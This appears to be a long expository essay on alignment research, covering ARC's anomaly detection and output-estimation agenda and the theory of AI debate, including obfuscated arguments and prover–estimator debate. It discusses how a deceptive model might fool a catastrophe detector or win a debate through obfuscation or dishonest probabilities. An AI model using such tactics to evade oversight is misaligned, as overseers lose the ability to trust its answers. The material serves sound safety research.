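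Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. An input that looks normal can still cause unusual processing. Let *f*(*x*) be some property of the model's output on input *x*, such as whether the diamond looks safe, and let *E*[*f*] be its average over the training cases. For a new input *x*\*, the task is to work out how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − *E*[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that normally make *f* vary.

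Christiano suggested practising on the Game of Life. In every training case, a single glider, a small pattern that moves diagonally, travels between two sensors, so the second detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first. The detector must flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors with the same timing. He thought ordinary training could probably solve such small cases, but that solving them by comparing mechanisms would be harder and more likely to carry over to difficult ones.

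The plan removes the reporter, and with it the human simulator, so no part of the system has to put the predictor's knowledge into words. Human concepts come in only when people choose the training cases. But the plan can only warn people, not answer their questions. If no training case included a cleaner, one who lifts the diamond, wipes the pedestal and puts the diamond back might set off the same alarm as a thief who swaps in a fake. The original ELK statement required a model that could tell the two apart when questioned.

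Christiano said that ARC was spending about a third of its research on formalising heuristic arguments and another third on using them to detect anomalies. It also had to find explanations for what models do. ARC argued in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check candidates would make this a search with a clear objective. But Christiano thought there was a good chance that the search would be impossible.

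### A conjecture about coincidences

The plan relies on ARC's belief that something in a trained network's structure must explain why it predicts its data far better than a random network does. The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds a similar general principle, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In early 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this principle into a conjecture about circuits.

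A reversible circuit is a network of logic gates that never sends two different inputs to the same output. Take a reversible circuit *C* that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. It has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verification algorithm *V*, running in polynomial time, that reads *C* and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

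- For every *C* that has property *P*, some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

To see why *P* would be an outrageous coincidence, take *n* = 10. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of its inputs, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is about *e*^(−1024), or 10^(−445). In general it is about *e*^(−2ⁿ).

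Some circuits have property *P*. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones, and its structure makes the reason obvious. The conjecture is that every circuit with property *P* has some such structure, and that a short string can identify it.

ARC needed several attempts to state this conjecture. An early version used circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the output was always 1. But *V* could pass that test by running the circuit on a few random inputs and accepting if every output was 1, without finding any reason for the pattern. In the final version, an input that violates *P* may be too rare to find by sampling. If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the much stronger claim that a short proof exists whenever a property like *P* holds. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence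 conjecture* later proved that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself.

This is the easiest of ARC's restatements for an outsider to attack, since it needs no opinion about AI, cameras or knowledge. ARC wrote that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and move to another line of research. A proof would help ARC less, because *V* might accept advice that doesn't describe any structure, and the conjecture gives no method for finding the advice.

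ARC also wants explanations that an algorithm can read, rather than ones written for people, because it doubts that people will be able to understand the dangerous structures in a network. This avoids the translation into human concepts that made imitative generalization fail, but ELK requires that translation.

### The matching sampling principle

A conjecture that explanations exist doesn't specify how good an explanation has to be, and ELK offered little help with measuring progress. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. In 2025 ARC adopted the measurable standard of estimating a network's average output at least as well as someone could by running the network on random inputs.

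Eric Neyman and colleagues explained the aim in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*. Suppose developers want to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. If catastrophes are rare, they could run the model for years without seeing one. But suppose they understand the model well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. They can then roughly estimate the three chances from about three million runs and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

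The matching sampling principle covers any architecture *M* that takes a context *c* and an input *x* and returns a number. It holds that there is an estimator *G* for *M* such that, for every setting θ of the parameters, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which *G* meets three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

1. *G* takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the model.
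2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of 1/ε² random samples: *E*_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *E*_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² · *E*_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The problem uses multiple contexts because, with only one average to estimate, π could just be the answer. With multiple contexts, π is too short to list every answer, so it has to describe something about how the model works.

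Nobody has defined "mechanistic". The working rule at ARC is never to assume that behaviour nobody has examined resembles behaviour somebody has. Michael Winer, a researcher there, illustrates it in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from 2026. He asks what fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors. (The number 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so it has three.) Let λ(*i*) be +1 if *i* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average:

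*S* = (1/2³⁰) · Σ λ(*i*)

The fraction is then (1 + *S*)/2. In an invented example, an ordinary sampler checks 10,000 random numbers and finds that 5,100 have an even number of factors and 4,900 an odd number, so the values of λ add up to 200. It divides 200 by 10,000 to get *S* = 0.02 and estimates the fraction at 51 per cent.

The mechanistic estimator presumes that λ is +1 about half the time and that its value at one number has no bearing on its value at another. Its estimate of *S* before any checking is therefore zero. Checking 10,000 numbers gives it no information about the other billion, so it divides 200 by 2³⁰, which gives *S* ≈ 0.0000002 and an answer of 50.00001 per cent.

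If the presumptions are right, the surplus of 200 is luck, and disregarding it is reasonable even though it may look like a refusal to learn from evidence. The values of λ up to 2³⁰ would then typically add up to about ±2¹⁵, or ±32,768, which puts *S* within about 0.00003 of zero. A sampler with 10,000 checks is typically wrong by about 0.01, some 300 times as much.

If the presumptions are wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible. According to Winer, mathematicians had proved the presumption about the average, and the one about independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. ARC's broader bet is that whenever such a presumption fails, it fails for a reason, and that an estimator given this reason as advice will produce a good estimate again.

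### Random networks

The main success so far concerns the multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs.

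Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and computes a summary of each layer's values from the summary of the layer before, without running any input through the network. The summaries consist of cumulants, which include averages, variances, covariances and higher-order terms that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. If the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ as the number of units per layer, *n*, grows.

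Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers, the method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², which is *n* times as long. The proof applies when the functions between the layers are polynomials and ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*².

They also tested networks 256 units wide, with a more common function between the layers. For the same amount of computation, their method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling.

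The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 per cent. Sampling with that much computation would almost always find no such event, and on average it does worse than always guessing zero. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms.

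A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge for ELK to elicit. The guarantees don't extend to trained networks, whose weights have structure that the presumptions don't account for. Perhaps for this reason, when Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the process was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Neyman and colleagues had reported substantial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the final layer of weights is trained, but they had not finished the method.

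### Why the center wants to watch training

A trained network's structure might be completely hidden. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Winer describes it as a way of scrambling a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A neural network is also a program, and if its weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless in the worst case, even if a short explanation existed.

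ARC proposes recording each piece of structure as training adds it, before anything can hide it. *Competing with sampling* calls this version of the principle "train and explain". A training algorithm turns a string of random bits into a network. An explaining algorithm receives the same bits, follows the training and produces π in about the same time. This might double the cost of training, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small expense if it avoids catastrophe.

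In 2022 Christiano argued that researchers could ignore where a model came from and explain its behaviour from its weights and inputs alone. Such an explanation may still exist, but ARC no longer expects to find it reliably in a finished network. The method would therefore be of little use to an auditor who receives the vault's predictor without a record of its training.

### What was still missing in 2026

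Winer's overview describes the full procedure ARC hopes for. Developers would watch training, turn the structure they find into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that probability. Most of this doesn't exist yet. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying structure and using it as advice, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC had also spent very little time on real-world data, or on what an AI should be aligned to.

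Mechanistic anomaly detection had become an optional part of ARC's agenda. According to Winer, it would solve both deceptive behaviour and reward hacking if it worked, but nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture or had serious evidence for it. He had no idea how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC did. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well at all.

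David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for a little over a year, had already explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical. He calls one obstacle capacity allocation. An explanation is built piece by piece with limited computation, so there has to be a way to decide which parts of the model's behaviour matter enough to explain. For the vault's predictor, all the computation could go to explaining how light falls on the walls, leaving none to explain what keeps the diamond in place. Matolcsi thinks that solving this problem is crucial for explaining anything interesting, and that nobody knows how. ARC recommended his posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans.

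In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi also explains why ARC originally wanted anomaly detection. It was never quite clear when a behaviour counted as explained, so ARC chose two practical tasks that a good explanation should make possible: detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare events. The matching sampling principle develops the second task, but anomaly detection, which came from ELK, has no comparable standard.

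### The forecasts of 2021

In the ELK report, Christiano put the chance that the problem has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50 per cent. He gave a 25 per cent chance of enough progress within a year to qualitatively change the picture. His co-authors held somewhat different views, but the report expressed optimism that by the end of 2022 the team would be significantly closer to a solution or to a clear sense of why the problem was hard.

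By November 2022 ARC had a new plan and a paper on heuristic estimators, but it still had no training method that survived every counterexample and no counterexample that ruled out every method. Mostly, it had replaced one open problem with three others. Whether this was the major progress Christiano had in mind is debatable, and most readers of his forecast would have expected something else. His other forecast, about whether a solution exists, can't be scored yet, because ARC's published work up to the middle of 2026 contains neither a solution nor a proof that there isn't one.

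### What a perfect estimator would do for the vault

If the matching sampling principle is true and ARC finds a fast estimator for the vault's predictor, developers could use the estimator to learn how often the AI's plans lead to footage that looks wrong, even if that happens once in a billion times. To learn how often the diamond is missing, they would also need a function that recognises a missing diamond in the predictor's internal state, and finding that function is again the problem of ontology identification.

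Neyman and colleagues' scheme uses a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They acknowledge that a smart enough model could fool the detector and that catastrophes may be too rare to find by sampling. The matching sampling principle addresses rarity, but they mostly set aside the problem of a fooled detector. Winer meets the same difficulty when he asks what an AI should be aligned to. He considers it a real technical problem, and the most neglected part of the agenda, to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good.

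Anomaly detection was supposed to close the gap by comparing each case with ordinary ones, instead of defining what it means for the diamond to be missing. Without anomaly detection, a solution to the mathematical problem would still be valuable against an AI that behaves well in training and very rarely does something people would recognise as terrible, but it would not catch a thief who leaves a perfect picture of the diamond on the screen.

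## Attempts to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, 2023–2026

After 2020 Barnes and Christiano mostly left debate for other work. Geoffrey Irving, who had helped to invent it, kept going, first at Google DeepMind and then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. From 2023 he and his colleagues turned the informal description of obfuscated arguments into a series of theorems. The institute's hopes for debate depend on solving the problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists three things developers would need before they could rely on debate to reward the right behaviour: a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviours.

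### Writing the whole argument out

The 2018 theorem assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for the honest debater, which is limited to polynomial time, not much more than it would need to solve the problem alone. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation.

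They treat human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions, and they count how often the judge has to consult it. The simplest version of their debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her work. Where a step depends on human judgement, she predicts what a human would say.
2. Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a human if necessary. If the step is right, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

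If the work takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*. The number of questions put to humans does not depend on *T*.

People don't always agree, so the main theorem covers judgements that vary. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She predicts that three quarters of human raters would call the study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the proportion who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

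This version needs an extra condition, because errors of 1/*T* in the predictions could add up over *T* steps to a completely different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a small change in the human answers changes the probability of the conclusion by at most *K* times as much. The number of human answers needed grows with *K*² and doesn't depend on the length of the work. But even with *K* = 1, the printed protocol has the judge look for discrepancies of one part in 600, which takes roughly 20 million human answers.

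Obfuscated arguments can't defeat this kind of debate, because Alice has to write out the whole argument and Bob can find any wrong step by reading it. But the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write down. The theorems cover problems in NP and MA, with human judgement added as a black box, which is about as far as Barnes and Christiano had expected debate to get. The paper's conclusion leaves open whether an honest debater could also win efficiently when no argument of manageable length would let a human check the answer.

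### Steps an AI can judge and steps a human can judge

A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, explains why this open case matters. Any computation an AI performs could in principle be broken down into steps that a human can judge, because human judgement is also a computation, and computer scientists generally believe that one kind of computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be too large to be practical. For example, an AI may answer a question in a few steps using shortcuts it learned from its entire training data, while justifying those shortcuts to a human would mean going back through the data.

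The post represents the AI's shortcuts with a second black box. The box can answer every question a human can and some a human can't, and it may also answer "I don't know". Each of its answers can be expanded into a longer series of steps that a human can judge.

The expansion suggests a shorter debate. Suppose the AI's version of an argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 human steps. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If Alice writes the short version and then expands only the one step Bob picks, she writes 2,000.

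The saving disappears if Alice lies about what she knows. She can split the question into 1,000 subquestions that the AI can't answer with its shortcuts, then assert an answer to each. One answer is wrong, but neither debater knows which, so Bob would have to expand them all. In the RSA example, Alice would claim to know, for each of many ranges, that it contains no factor.

One idea in the post is for Bob to expose the bluff with a test question. In the RSA case, he can multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, and she can't tell his number from the one in the debate. If she claims to know, he can show that she is bluffing.

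This depends on Bob being able to construct a question whose answer he already knows. For example, nobody can work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to an input that produces it. If Alice's subquestions all ask for an input that produces one fixed output, Bob can't construct such a question, because he can't find the input either. If the question may specify any output, he can choose an input first and compute the output from it.

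A reader raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy of Alice could just say she doesn't know. The reply conceded that this answer would count against her only if Bob's question was about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to define "about as hard" precisely. It added that a better protocol was coming.

### Prover–estimator debate

The better protocol appeared in June 2025. In earlier forms of debate, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask him only to say how likely each part of it is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in the probabilities given by Bob, the estimator. The debate runs like this:

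1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward, which is larger the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
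4. The judge compares Bob's probability for the current claim with what his new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, she loses by the same rule.
5. Alice picks one subclaim to contest, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. Once a claim is simple enough, a human decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer and whether she named the right direction.

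Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise with each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier.

The paper compares the debate to code review. A reviewer can often tell that a large program probably has a bug without being able to find it. Under the old rules, that reviewer loses if the programmer asks to see the bug. In prover–estimator debate, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the programmer's claims, and the programmer has to show that the probabilities are too low, for instance by running tests.

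### A worked example

Suppose a debate is about whether a drug works, and everyone agrees that it does if more than half of ten clinical trials are sound. A human can judge any single trial. The debate has only one split, with 0.25 points at stake on the first answer, 0.5 on the consistency check and 1 on the human's verdict.

Suppose the drug works, all ten trials are sound, and Alice says so. If Bob honestly gives every claim 100 per cent, Alice scores only 0.25, for the agreement.

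Now suppose that Bob lies and gives the drug only a 20 per cent chance of working. Alice gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for the first answer and says that his estimate is too low. Bob has two main options when she lists the trials. The first is to tell the truth about them, in which case his new probabilities imply that the drug certainly works. That is 80 percentage points above his earlier figure, so Alice gains 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

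Bob can also stay consistent, but then he must assign an 80 per cent chance to at least five trials being unsound. The least conspicuous way is to claim an 80 per cent chance that a random five are unsound, which gives each trial a 40 per cent chance of being unsound. Alice picks any trial, the human finds it sound, and she gains 0.4. Either way she ends with 0.45, so Bob has lost 0.2 by lying.

Next, suppose that Alice obfuscates by arguing for a false conclusion in ten steps, all of which must be right for the argument to work. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of zero, so Alice gets no reward for her first answer. He then says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, which gives each step a 90 per cent chance of being right. This is consistent with his probability of zero for the conclusion,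 so the consistency check gives no reward either.

Alice must now pick a step for the human to judge. If she says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the remaining time:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice also gets zero on average if she says that Bob's probability is too high, so Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. If Alice obfuscates again by splitting the chosen step into ten more, the error in Bob's probabilities shrinks from one in ten to one in a hundred, and she has even less to gain.

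### Why the honest argument has to be stable

The last case is an honest argument of the same shape, with ten steps that must all be right, and all of them are. A dishonest Bob can repeat the honest Bob's claim that the conclusion is false and one unknown step is wrong. Alice picks a step, the human finds it right, and she gains only 0.1. She would have scored 0.25 against an honest Bob, so lying helps Bob in this case.

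| The debate | First answer | Consistency | Human's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, ten trials, Bob honest | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True claim, ten trials, Bob lies and then tells the truth | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.45 |
| True claim, ten trials, Bob lies throughout | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| False claim, ten-step chain with a hidden flaw, Bob honest | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 |
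| True claim, ten-step chain, Bob lies | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The scores in the last two rows are close, and they get closer as the chain gets longer. With 1,000 steps, Alice would average 0 for the obfuscated argument and 0.001 for the honest one. Trainers would need a huge number of debates to detect the difference.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can cause only a limited error in the main claim. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most ε, his probability for the main claim may be wrong by at most ρε:

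|error in the main claim| ≤ ρ · ε

The argument from ten trials has ρ = 2, because to hide an 80-point error in the conclusion, Bob must be off by at least 40 points on some trial. The ten-step chain has ρ = 10, because a 10-point error on each step can turn a certain truth into a certain falsehood. In an argument like the chain, a dishonest Bob can be completely wrong about the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each step.

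The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 corrected the definition. The original limited how far off each probability could be once the earlier subclaims were settled, so it didn't cover correlated errors. Suppose Bob gives each of the ten trials a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If the trials fail independently, the chance that five or more are unsound is only about 0.16 per cent, so his errors barely affect the conclusion. But he can instead claim a 20 per cent chance that a random five are unsound. Each trial still has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, but the chance that the drug doesn't work is now 20 per cent. The revised definition covers errors correlated in any way.

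### What the theorems guarantee

The revised paper proves two results for debates of depth *d*. The first is completeness, meaning that an honest debater is rewarded when the truth has a good enough argument. If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable at every level, she can score at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. In the example with ten trials, this is 1/2², or 0.25.

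The second is soundness, meaning that dishonesty doesn't pay. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average score to

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Soundness doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. This is why Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as a condition for debate to be useful but not for it to be safe. Trainers could also tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked, since it would stay low if she couldn't find stable arguments.

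The proof of soundness starts with a Bob who treats all possible answers as equally likely. Whenever Alice can detect a pattern in his errors, the proof adjusts his probabilities to remove it. This ends after a limited number of adjustments, with a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't distinguish from the truth. But each adjustment uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a good Bob exists without giving trainers a way to build him. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

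Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have more than 10²⁹. The natural way to make an argument stable is to add more evidence, but that adds subclaims and so increases Bob's computation.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that any argument can be made stable if each human-judged claim at the bottom is supported by enough independent pieces of evidence, combined by a vote. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If nine of the ten trials had used the same faulty data, the vote would look robust but be worthless, so safety, too, would depend on somebody establishing independence by other means.

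Readers of the announcement *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) found two more assumptions. One reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the debaters have to be the same model or very similar ones, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about systematic bias in the human judges, such as rating gloomy claims as improbable. Alice could then choose subclaims on which the judges contradict themselves, and penalise Bob either for disagreeing with them or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue and was particularly worried about using debate to check AI-written safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

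### Had the problem been solved?

Barnes was the first to comment on the announcement. She was very impressed by the technical work, but said it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's on debate research, asked why. He thought the new result meant that obfuscation threatened only completeness. A dishonest AI could no longer benefit from it, but an honest one might still fail to prove its case. He expected this to be new to most people who had worried about the problem. He wondered whether Barnes had already known it, or whether she doubted the result because the proof only shows that a suitable Bob exists.

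Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. Anyone can stop dishonest arguments from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem posed in the 2020 report was how to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol could do this even for the report's own examples.

Irving said he agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the announcement itself says the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. So the disagreement was mainly about how much the theorem added to what was already known.

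Pfau had a point, because the new protocol is safer. Under the old rules, training could reward a model for obfuscating, which is worse than failing to reward it for honesty. But Barnes's reading fits the original problem better, because the goals in the 2020 report included having honest experts win. If all 30 or so claims in one of the report's half-finished physics arguments had to be right, ρ would be about 30 after a single split. In such a debate, the protocol would keep a liar from benefiting but give an honest expert almost no reward for being right.

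One of the two hopes Barnes saw was that the problem might rarely arise in practice, either because it is difficult to build an obfuscated argument for an arbitrary falsehood or because most of what debaters know has a compact and stable argument behind it. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Her counterexample was translation, an old hard case for amplification, because what a model knows about a language doesn't reduce to a few separate reasons.

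The other hope is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look if an argument contained a flaw. In mathematics they often would, because they have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is right, but nobody has such concepts for finding the factors of a huge number. Barnes noted that even this protocol wouldn't solve ELK, because a model may know things for which there is no argument a human could understand.

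Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs for a computer to check, and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This would help with long chains of strict deduction, but not with the long chains of physical intuition that had troubled Barnes and Christiano.

### Experiments that could detect obfuscation

Whether most true answers have stable arguments is partly an empirical question, but experiments on debate between language models mostly haven't tested it. Li, Xun and colleagues, who published their own protocol in 2026, wrote that several studies from 2023 and 2024 gave some evidence that debate helps weaker models judge the answers of stronger ones. Irving thought in 2025 that the follow-up experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. He wanted both more debates with human participants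 and datasets designed to provoke the problem.

Barnes asked for well-trained and better-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted success to mean that the judges get the right answer with very high reliability. Researchers more often test whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow, which leaves little room for the long arguments in which obfuscation occurs.

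Irving said he had recently been telling Pfau the same thing about high standards, because they distinguished Barnes's experiments from some of the later ones.

Pfau proposed a test of how often debaters can find stable arguments. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses some other theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that is not the one in the book. The honest debater would then have to argue from taste, explaining why one proof is more natural than another. Pfau admitted that it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

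Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training the debaters for different roles, unlike in most earlier experiments. One model should propose and defend a solution while the other looks for weaknesses and states its uncertainty in numbers. They also suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, since the theorem guarantees only that Bob has a good reply to any fixed strategy of Alice's.

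### Doing without the second debater

In 2026 several groups looked for stronger guarantees. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of a million logic gates can work out the answer, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits, because one debater writes down the output of every gate and the other points to a single gate for the judge to check. However, they returned to assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and can always find a gate whose output was given wrongly.

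*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI that has to prove its answer to a much weaker verifier. Debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and Chen, Kalai and Xi thought this might be unrealistic. Their method works if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements in it are wrong. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the verifier only has to check on the order of 100 judgements, however many the computation used.

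Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a reasonable requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right doesn't mean much. They also cite a proof that no method of this kind works for all computations. If the result depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all. So removing the second debater led them to a condition much like stability.

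### A limit on every protocol of this kind

The newest protocol makes the condition part of the rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a debate in which Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim for the next round.

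Their example is a claim that holds if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers do, and she is lying. The true share is at most a half, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed. If Bob picks at random from the two thirds, his chance of hitting a misdescribed paper is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single misdescribed paper would be enough to make this false, so a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding the lie. Bob would object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice would lose.

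The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from an older branch of complexity theory and is the same quantity as ρ in the revised version of prover–estimator debate. The first argument has ρ = 4 and the second has ρ = 50. In general, Bob can choose subclaims at random, with suitable weights, so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one even if he doesn't know where the flaw is.

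His chance of following the lie through all *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With three rounds, 99 subclaims in each and ρ = 4, this bound is 1 in 64. Running the debate about 300 times would catch a lying Alice with 99 per cent probability, whereas checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 claims.

This protocol covers the same problems as prover–estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger. They hold for each question, not just on average over many. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob no longer needs to tailor his reply to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

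They also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If the best available argument for an answer has sensitivity ρ at each of *d* levels, then any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^*d* queries to find a flaw. This formally supports Barnes and Christiano's informal conclusion of 2020 that a trustworthy argument must be small or robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had left open in 2025 whether stability was necessary or only a feature of their protocol. The new result shows that it is necessary when human judgement is treated as a black box.

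Debate therefore still can't establish a true answer whose only known argument is long and fragile, and under the new rules an honest Alice who offers that argument loses immediately. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping the assumption, common to all the earlier theory of debate, that human judgment is a black box. Protocols would have to use some structure in how people judge claims, so that learning the answer to one question also tells a debater something about where to look next.

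## What makes a restatement fruitful

A restatement can be fruitful in three ways. Other people may take up the problem, their work may produce results, and those results may help with what the failed scheme was meant to do. In the three cases here, restatements that succeeded in one way have not always succeeded in the others.

ELK attracted the most people. Many entered ARC's contest, and several research groups later ran experiments on the problem. But many of their results were negative, and nobody has published a training method that survives every counterexample.

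Far fewer people worked on the obfuscated arguments problem, and for years most of them were Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues. They produced the firmest results, including protocols backed by theorems. Li, Xun and colleagues then proved a limit on all protocols of that kind.

Over ten years, ontology identification led to a handful of papers and posts and one small worked example. Its main contribution came later, when it became a central part of ELK.

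None of the three has yet enabled developers to do what the original scheme promised. The obfuscated arguments problem has come closest, because prover–estimator debate stops a dishonest debater from benefiting by lying. But an honest debater whose argument is long and fragile still receives almost no reward.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Ontology identification | Obfuscated arguments | ELK |
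|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the scheme | Yes. It arises for any AI whose model of the world differs from ours | Partly. It needs a judge who relies on arguments broken into steps | Mostly. It needs a model trained on some task, but no planner or debate |
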